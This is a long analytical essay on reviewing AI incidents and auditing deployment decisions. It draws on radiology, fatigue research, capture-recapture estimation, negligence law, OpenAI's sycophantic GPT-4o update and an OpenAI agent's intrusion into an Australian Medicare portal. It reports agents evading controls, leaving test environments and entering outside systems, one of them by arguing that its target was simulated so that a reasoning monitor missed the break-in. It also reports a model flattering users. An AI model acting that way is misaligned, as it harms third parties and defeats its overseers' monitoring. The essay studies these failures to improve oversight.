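Radiologists have studied a similar problem for more than 50 years. After finding one abnormality in an image, they are more likely to miss another that they would usually have found on its own. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. The effect's original name, "satisfaction of search", comes from a 1960s guess that doctors who have found something feel satisfied and stop looking.

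For a long time the evidence was mostly against that guess. In an early test, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, but missed more. A later test found shorter searches, but its 30-second limit cut the readers off in more than 80% of trials. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* rejected altogether the idea that readers stop searching early. There is better support for two other explanations, that finding one thing makes people look for more of the same kind or that it keeps part of their attention occupied.

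New experiments have revived the original guess, though early stopping now looks like one cause among several. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid faint faces in photographs of forests and jungles and asked 60 members of the public to find them. They spent an average of 30 seconds on each photograph. A smaller group of working radiologists did the same task. Both groups missed more of the hard-to-see faces when the photograph also contained an obvious one, and the people who gave up soonest after finding the obvious face missed the most. That last result is a correlation, so carelessness may explain both the early stopping and the missed faces.

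None of these studies measured tiredness, and searching a photograph for half a minute is very different from reading company records for six weeks. I would apply the precaution to incident reviews, but not the percentages. *Why we still miss breast cancers* advises radiologists to survey the whole mammogram in a fixed order before focusing on the main finding. A review team can likewise go through the logs, instructions, tests, approvals and suppliers once before pursuing its first good lead. Otherwise, reviewers who find a blank page in the heater manual may spend the next week looking for more blank pages.

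The best-known evidence on fatigue is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 2011 study of 1,112 parole rulings in Israel found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none just before a break, and about 65% again after it. Critics pointed out that the cases weren't in random order, because prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last before the break. The psychologist Andreas Glöckner added in 2016 that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would produce much of the same pattern even if they weren't tired.

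"Ego depletion", the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply which effort uses up, has weaker support. In 2010, a meta-analysis of 198 tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. When 23 laboratories all ran the same experiment, on 2,141 people in total, they found an effect of 0.04, and a later project with 3,531 people found 0.06.

A trial covering nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening also counts against a strong effect, at least over short periods. Two people read each mammogram there, usually in the same order, so both might be tired when they reach the same images. Researchers had the second reader go through half of the batches in a different order. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the changed order and 0.87% without it.

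Lack of sleep certainly harms attention, so it would be wrong to conclude from these experiments that tired people review as well as rested ones. The experiments lasted minutes or hours, whereas an incident team may work long days for weeks. But nobody has a good figure for how many errors such a team misses. New people's different assumptions are at least as good a reason to bring them in as their being rested.

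### Tens of thousands of incidents

AI developers now have far more incidents than their staff can review. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, in some cases by evading controls.

The figure comes from unnamed sources. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some of the tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm. The scale is plausible, though, because developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. If 2% of 500,000 runs went wrong, there would be 10,000 incidents. Mills gives an actual rate of 1.5% for attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 to leave its test environment, but Anthropic had designed those tests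 so that the model could finish the task only by leaving. The rate is therefore weak evidence about ordinary use.

The METR and Redwood team spent 18 working days on one incident, even with AI doing most of the reading. At that pace, reviewing 20,000 incidents would take more than 1,600 people a year. Even at one hour per incident, it would take ten people a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

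Developers therefore have to choose which incidents to review first. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* said that OpenAI orders its review by the type and severity of the impact on outsiders. That's a reasonable way to find the people who need help first. But it puts near misses last, and a company that receives new incidents every week may never get to them.

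Grouping cases also saves work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a further set of cases, which it describes as much less severe than the break-ins, into four categories of behaviour. One investigation per category is manageable, but the replays of the break-ins showed that cases that look alike can have different causes. Reviewers should examine several cases from each group before applying one explanation to all of them.

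Volume can also make individual readers less accurate. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* cites an experiment in which people searched for targets that became steadily rarer. They found about 93% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but only about 70% when 1% did. A reviewer who has read 99 harmless transcripts may likewise be more likely to miss a problem in the hundredth, though nobody seems to have tested this.

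### When the next incident arrives

A review can find the right causes and still change nothing because another failure takes everyone's attention. J. Paul Reed, who analyses incidents at Netflix, describes the usual pattern in ACM Queue (2019). A group meets for an hour, spends most of it discussing what happened, and lists repairs towards the end. Some of the repairs go into a tracking system. Then a promised feature or another critical incident takes up the time meant for the repairs.

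Reed offers this as a pattern engineers will recognise, but doesn't measure how often it happens. He cites survey data in which 91% of respondents considered collecting and recording repairs the core purpose of their reviews, which would mean that many companies judge a review by the part most likely to lapse.

Suppose the large retailer's reviews produce five repairs a month and its engineers complete three. After a year, 24 repairs are outstanding. One of them is the rule that passes gas questions to a person, listed between a spelling correction and a request for a new dashboard.

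Abandoning a repair is sometimes reasonable. Reed spent three months observing 12 engineers at a company that let teams decline repairs, for instance because they could recover quickly from small outages and had more important work. Reviewers can allow for this by giving each repair an owner and a date, and requiring a named person to record the reason if the company drops it. When a new incident takes the engineers away, that person also has to say which repairs will wait and who bears the risk. If a company can't prevent a backlog of 24 repairs, its reviewers should probably recommend fewer.

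### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Software engineers have borrowed a method from wildlife biology to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed. Biologists mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. In the early 1990s, researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories applied the method to software inspections in which two or more people looked for faults independently.

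Suppose two reviewers of the heater accident work separately from the same records. Anna lists 12 errors and Ben lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Anna therefore found 6 of Ben's 10, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors, there are 20 in total, because 12 is 60% of 20.

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves about 4 that neither saw. The estimate depends heavily on the overlap.

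| Errors on both lists | Estimated total | Found by either | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 6 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 9 | 13 | 13 | 0 |

With lists this short, the standard error is about 3, so any total from 16 to about 25 would be plausible. A third person should decide which entries match, because Anna may write "no safety tests" where Ben writes "tested only refunds". That person should also strike out entries that aren't errors, because these entries seldom appear on both lists and so inflate the estimate.

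The more serious flaw is that the formula assumes every error is equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Suppose there are 30 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 20 hard ones. Each reviewer will list about 11 errors (9 easy and 2 hard), and about 8 will appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 15. Together the reviewers have found about 14, so they think they are missing one error when they are missing about 16.

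The estimate comes out too low because nearly all the errors both reviewers find are easy ones, so the overlap shows how good they are at finding easy errors. Some errors may be impossible for either of them to find, for example because the only evidence is at a supplier that refused to talk, and those can't affect the estimate at all. Tests of such methods on software have also found that estimates can be much too low when there are only a few inspectors. A result of four unseen errors is best read as "probably at least four".

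Dividing the work between the reviewers can cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. If Anna reads only logs and Ben reads only emails, they may find only two of the same errors, and the formula will give a total of 60. Reviewers should have different backgrounds but see all the same evidence.

Two copies of one AI model make a particularly poor pair of reviewers. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught its break-ins. They would have missed the worst one, because the monitor accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that the target was simulated. A second copy of that monitor might well accept the same argument, and the two would then agree almost perfectly on a list missing its most important entry. A person, or a model from another developer, would make a better second reviewer.

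Anthropic's own searches show how easily the formula can give false reassurance. The first search found three incidents and the wider one found four, including the same three. The formula therefore estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which implies that none were missed. But it assumes the searches were independent, and the designers of the wider search already knew what to look for.

### Deciding when to stop

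A day without new findings can mean that the team has found all the causes or that it is tired, and reviewers often assume the first. Rotating in someone who hasn't worked on the case helps to tell which. Near the end of the review, this person should spend a day or two with the records before seeing the catalogue. If the heater shop's newcomer finds three serious errors in a day that the team missed, the team stopped too soon.

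When there are too many incidents to review, a developer should take the most severe ones first and add a random sample of the rest. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a failure type that makes up 1% of incidents. It has only a 3% chance of including a type that makes up one in 10,000, so it can't replace the search for severe cases. To test that search, somebody can slip 20 known serious cases into the queue. If the reviewers catch 14, they are probably missing about 30% of the real ones too, or more if the planted cases are easier to spot.

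The catalogue should also state why the reviewers stopped, with the date and the name of whoever decided. The Institution of Chemical Engineers notes that the people in charge often promise "to leave no stone unturned", although many things may constrain an investigation. "The contract ended on Friday with 400 transcripts unread" is an acceptable reason, and far more useful to a reader than the promise. If the reviewers stopped because nobody could think of anything else, they should write that down too.

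Finally, every catalogue needs an entry headed "unexplained" that names particular facts the listed errors don't account for. A general line for other causes isn't enough, because the volunteers in the car experiment had one and hardly used it. At the heater shop, the entry might read: "We don't know why the chatbot suggested opening a window. Neither the manual nor the instructions mention one, and the developer has not searched its training data." Reviewers who leave the entry empty should have to explain how they accounted for everything.

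## Auditing the decision to deploy

A *deployment audit* examines whether the decision to deploy met a stated standard, whatever happened afterwards. Even a complete error catalogue doesn't establish whether a launch was acceptable, because it doesn't include a standard for how much care the developer owed.

The auditor should choose the standard before reading the entries, or she may pick whichever one leads to the verdict she already prefers. Five standards are useful for AI deployments.

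| Standard | What the auditor asks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety policy | Did the launch follow the rules in force that day? | A vague policy is easy to follow |
| Industry practice at the time | Did comparable developers take this precaution? | A whole industry can be careless |
| Expected cost and benefit | Did the precaution cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent? | Somebody has to estimate a probability, and hindsight inflates it |
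| Response to warnings | Did someone with authority answer each serious concern, with reasons? | A company that discourages concerns has few to answer |
| Conduct once it knew | How quickly did it limit the harm and tell the people affected? | People may dispute when it knew |

One entry can pass some of these tests and fail others. The heater shop had no safety policy, so leaving gas questions out of its testing broke no policy. If other shops of its size also tested only refunds, it followed trade practice. But testing gas questions would have taken an afternoon and the possible harm was a death, so the omission fails when effort is weighed against harm. The unanswered email counts against the manager if he read it. If the shop left the chatbot running for a week after the customer's husband phoned, it fails the last test however good its earlier decisions were.

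Developers can hardly object when an auditor holds them to their own policy. But a company can then pass easily because it promised little, or fail over a missing signature because it promised a lot. The auditor should therefore report separately whether the developer followed its policy and whether the policy was good enough.

Industry practice has a similar flaw. In March 1928, two tugs each lost a barge of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios then. The American judge Learned Hand still found the tugs at fault in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

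### The cost-benefit test

Hand later offered a way to decide which precautions are sensible. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

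In a deployment audit, P should be the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the chance of harm. Delaying deployment has no value as a precaution if it leaves that chance unchanged, even if the chance is high.

Suppose a developer could have delayed a launch for more testing at a cost of $2 million, including its customers' losses from waiting. The tests would have lowered the chance of a $100 million harm. A careful estimate of the reduction before the launch is one percentage point, but a reviewer estimates six after the harm.

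| Estimate | Reduction in risk | Size of harm | Expected harm avoided | Verdict on refusing the $2 million delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made before the launch | 1 point | $100 million | $1 million | Defensible |
| Made after the failure | 6 points | $100 million | $6 million | Not defensible |
| Harm revised after the failure | 1 point | $300 million | $3 million | Not defensible |

Every row describes the same launch. In the last row, the reviewer keeps the original probability but uses the damage that actually occurred, although people could reasonably have expected only $100 million. Hindsight can therefore distort L as well as P, and an auditor who is careful about one may overlook the other.

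The break-even point is two percentage points, since 2% of $100 million is $2 million. Hindsight bias changes the verdict only when the break-even point lies between the estimate made before the failure and the one made after it. If the delay had cost $100,000, the break-even point would have been a tenth of a point, and both reviewers would have condemned the launch. An auditor should calculate the break-even point first, because the exact probability doesn't matter if every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. If a panel that hasn't heard the outcome gives estimates from half a point to four points, the auditor should conclude that the decision was close.

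Even if a developer was right to refuse the delay, it may have been wrong to take no other precautions. Suppose a $50,000 test would have lowered the risk by half a percentage point. That reduction would have been worth $500,000, ten times the cost of the test, so skipping the test was probably an avoidable mistake. The auditor also has to evaluate the cheaper precautions, because a company defending its launch will usually compare it with the most expensive alternative.

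A more basic problem is that the formula treats a dollar of the developer's money like a dollar of anyone else's, although the developer would have paid for the delay and strangers suffered the harm. Some people would reject any calculation that weighs a customer's life against a launch date. They can require a larger margin of safety, for example by asking developers to take any precaution that costs less than five times the expected harm it prevents, but they should announce the multiplier before they see the case.

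### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published four days after the release, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said almost nothing about testing. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, it described the evidence it had used to decide to launch. Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to "a good outage postmortem".

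According to the second account, the offline tests, which use prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions but released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

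*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the update, known internally as HH, beat several other candidates in the trial partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users and prolonged conversations too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

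OpenAI gives a milder account, in which nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts may be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy in Slack but wrote only about tone in its formal report. An auditor could settle this in minutes by checking the Slack channel's creation date and first messages.

| Decision | Verdict on the public evidence | What outsiders can't see |
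|---|---|---|
| Training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Defensible to try | How heavily OpenAI weighted the ratings, and whether it measured their effect |
| Launching without a sycophancy test | Probably an unforced mistake | What the test would have cost, and who decided it could wait |
| Launching despite the testers' unease | Poor | What the testers wrote, and how often they had objected to updates that went well |
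| Withdrawing the update | Good | When staff first saw the problem |
| Returning to the March version | Doubtful | What tests of that version had shown, and which others were available |

The missing test shows why an auditor needs more than one standard. The launch seems to have followed OpenAI's procedure, which did not require a sycophancy test. But the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had adopted an aim without checking whether its models met it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Such tests were therefore possible, though that doesn't prove that other companies would have blocked a launch over a bad result. It is also uncertain how much effort a test would have taken, though OpenAI was already working on such evaluations and only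 had to speed them up.

The decision to overrule the testers is harder to judge fairly. Looking back, OpenAI says the testers were "hinting at something important". But it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and if testers had said that each of them felt slightly off, the company could have learned very little from the comment about HH. So the auditor should read the testers' notes on all five updates.

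A stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on those notes, is that OpenAI treated the trial as settling the testers' concern when it couldn't. People who enjoy flattery will give a flattering chatbot good ratings and come back to it, so HH could have won the trial either by being better or by being more flattering. OpenAI didn't need hindsight to see this, since a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and OpenAI says it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Somebody could have spent a day giving HH bad business plans and comparing its replies with the previous version's. OpenAI thought the update too subtle to announce in advance, so it's hard to see what harm a short delay would have done.

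OpenAI acted quickly once users complained. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. The first account described GG as more balanced. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Restoring GG was a second deployment decision, made when everyone involved knew about sycophancy, so it deserves a stricter audit than the first. OpenAI may have had good reasons to prefer a version its engineers knew they could run safely at that scale, but it hasn't published them.

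Altman and other executives had also received a warning in March, when users began emailing them about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Altman passed the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. No public evidence shows whether the people who approved HH knew about the emails.

The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. An auditor shouldn't attribute all of these cases to HH, because it was live for only a few days and some of the conversations had begun earlier. An audit of HH alone would therefore probably miss the decisions that affected these people most.

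### The Medicare portal

A delay after an incident is discovered is easier to judge than the decision to launch. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave to parliament in November to reconstruct what happened next.

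| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
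| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

Australia waited 84 days for the email, though OpenAI had documented the intrusion by the 55th day. To decide whether OpenAI should have run the test in that form, an auditor has to estimate how likely an intrusion looked in June. To judge the first 55 days, she similarly has to estimate what good monitoring would have noticed. She needs no such estimate for the last 29 days, because OpenAI already had a record of the intrusion and sending an email takes almost no effort.

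In its defence, OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the interval "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more before speaking to those affected, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

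An auditor can test this defence by comparing the internal record of 12 August with the email of 10 September. If the email contained important facts that OpenAI had established in between, some of the wait was useful, though OpenAI could still have sent a short warning in August and the details later. If the two documents contain much the same information, the wait was not useful.

Other organisations have been both quicker and slower than OpenAI to report incidents. In July, four days after it began searching its transcripts, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered. It had only three incidents to deal with, whereas OpenAI was searching billions of runs and eventually notified more than 100 organisations. Services Australia has itself been slow, taking 50 days or more to report 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, according to iTnews' *Services Australia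 may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days looks ordinary by comparison, but, as with the tugs, a common delay may still be a bad one.

Some outcome bias remains. The anger in Australia may make 29 days seem worse than the same delay over an obscure website. The judgment also depends on what OpenAI knew on 12 August. If a security engineer had written a page about the intrusion, the company knew much more than if its software had only flagged one run among thousands. The auditor should measure the delay from when a person understood that the agent had entered someone else's system, and apply the same rule to the Australian officials, who took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

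### Who may audit

OpenAI's email of 10 September is public, but most of the documents these audits need are not, so the auditor needs someone to grant or compel access. In WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research complained that the public relies on developers to investigate incidents thoroughly and report them honestly, and that developers were doing neither.

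In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a developer and examine its safety practices. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training, question staff, and see how the company decides to release a model. This would suit a deployment audit well, because an evaluator who is present when managers approve a launch can record her opinion before anyone knows the outcome.

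Anthropic's financial ties to its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, are in dispute. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and is discussing trials with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

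Companies pay their financial auditors too, so payment alone doesn't disqualify an auditor. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the public learned that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would probably have excluded Accenture.

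An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid also matters. Factories there normally hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some factories a randomly chosen auditor, paid from a central fund, and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution readings are also far easier to recheck than a judgement about a launch. But AI developers could copy the arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators.

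The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a developer that doesn't cooperate with its auditor risks only embarrassment.

State legislators have considered firmer arrangements. Illinois's SB 315 would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let the public report their misconduct. California's SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems. As first introduced in 2025, it also gave certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. That would make the certifier's independence even more important, because a lenient certificate would weaken some injured people's lawsuits. These bills can change, so developers should check their current text and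 status before relying on them.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare incident. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans a regulator that could evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027. Such a regulator wouldn't need an invitation to examine a model. But the government has published only the review's recommendations, not its findings, so outsiders can't check how well the first official inquiry of this kind was carried out.

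### Candour and accountability

An auditor would like to read what engineers said in a blameless review, but if the company's opponents can then quote those statements in court, engineers will say less in future reviews.

American aviation law separates the analysis of an accident from the facts. Under the NTSB's rules, lawyers in a suit for damages can't use the Board's own report, which includes its conclusions about the cause, but they can use its investigators' separate factual reports. Investigators can testify about what they saw, but can't give their opinion of who was at fault. A victim's family therefore has access to many of the same facts but has to hire its own experts to interpret them. The ban on using the Board's report applies only to claims for damages, so it doesn't prevent a prosecution.

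Hospitals have a comparable arrangement under a 2005 federal law, which protects the analyses they prepare for outside patient safety organisations but not patients' medical records.

When incident reports aren't protected from disclosure in lawsuits, investigators may put less in writing, as has happened in cybersecurity. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on a large data breach to customers who were suing it. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods (2023) interviewed dozens of people in the field and found that lawyers often direct breach investigations and discourage investigators from writing down their findings or recommendations. Lawyers for an AI developer have the same reasons to limit what a report contains.

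Many people will object that developers could abuse this protection. A company could attach embarrassing emails to a safety review and claim that the law protects them, or confess to a reckless launch to escape the penalty. To prevent the first abuse, the law should protect only what the review creates, mainly interviews and analysis, and never the launch file. That file existed before the review and the company would have created it anyway, so giving it to a court or an auditor would not discourage anyone from talking to reviewers.

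Under the aviation reporting system that NASA runs, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid the penalty, though the regulator can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. A similar system for AI could exclude concealment and any launch that went ahead despite an explicit internal warning of serious harm.

The objection is still partly right. An interview may contain the only proof that a manager read a warning and ignored it. The manager may escape accountability if the law protects the interview, but without that protection he'll probably stay silent and the proof will never exist. Lawmakers have to choose, and nobody has measured how much more candid such protection would make an AI developer.

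The size of the penalty can also affect whether a company reports at all. Suppose a company that doesn't report an incident has a 10% chance of being found out by outsiders and fined $50 million. Its expected fine is $5 million. If it cares only about money, it will report promptly when doing so brings a fine of $2 million, but not when the fine is $10 million.

The Medicare incident resembles this example. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the intrusion if OpenAI hadn't reported it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's summary, says companies that report in time are expected to receive some protection from penalties, but the government hasn't said how long they will have to report. A limit of 30 days from discovery might have excused OpenAI's delay, but a limit of five days would not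 have.

### Checking that recommendations were carried out

A recommendation is easier to verify if it describes something an outsider could observe. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third Australian recommendation, that the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the reporting as mandatory, and he may well deliver it, but the government could satisfy the written recommendation by discussing mandatory reporting without introducing it.

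The organisation that has to make a change shouldn't decide when it is finished. In September 2023, an internal audit recommended that Services Australia set up a central register of suspected data breaches, because the agency was missing the legal deadline for assessing them. The agency reported that the recommendations were closed the following month. The national auditor later noted that it had not verified this. The NTSB, by contrast, decides whether a response to one of its recommendations is acceptable, and publishes the status of each.

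Verification can go through three stages. Take the rule that passes gas questions to a person at the heater shop.

1. Does the rule exist? The auditor finds it in the live version of the chatbot's instructions, with the date on which somebody added it.
2. Does it work? She asks the chatbot 300 varied questions about gas. If it passes every one to a person, she can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1% of similar questions.
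3. Does it keep working? She repeats the test after the next model update, and checks that somebody answers the customers who are passed on.

A stronger check is possible because OpenAI promised, after the GPT-4o update, to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release. If it has kept HH and GG, an auditor could put both through the new process without telling the staff which versions they are. Approval of HH would show that the problem remains, but rejection would be only weak evidence of a fix, because the designers of the process knew exactly how HH had failed. The auditor should therefore also ask for a list of later releases that were delayed or blocked under the process. An empty list after a year would be suspicious, though it could mean that the models had improved.

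Outsiders can audit a little of the decision to deploy from public sources. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements about sycophancy with its observed actions. That method can reveal a broken promise about a public product, but not whether an internal test exists.

### Whether reviews change later deployments

Outside AI, there is fair evidence that reviewing performance improves it. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples of teams and individuals and found that those who held debriefs performed about 25% better on average. Many of the debriefs followed training exercises, where people soon repeat a similar task, whereas a developer's next launch may use a different model and different staff.

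Carrying out a recommendation doesn't guarantee the expected benefit. Surgical checklists had cut deaths in an early trial, so Ontario told its hospitals to use them. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals there, which reported almost universal compliance. The share of patients who died within 30 days of surgery went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some hospitals may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

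For AI, the evidence is a few before-and-after comparisons. In May 2025, xAI promised stricter review of changes to Grok's instructions, but in July an update revived old instructions that led Grok to write antisemitic posts. Anthropic promised better quality tests in 2025 and missed another decline in quality in 2026, though in a different part of its products.

OpenAI's record after the GPT-4o update is more encouraging. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5, released in August 2025, flattered users less and challenged delusional ideas more. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. The review of the April update, press coverage, a wrongful-death lawsuit filed that August, and research on emotional dependence that OpenAI had begun the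 previous year may all have contributed. With one company and no comparison group, nobody can separate their effects.

The pressure behind the original decision remained. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told all staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An auditor who wants to know whether OpenAI learned from HH should ask for the launch files from those months and look for an update that users liked and the testers did not.
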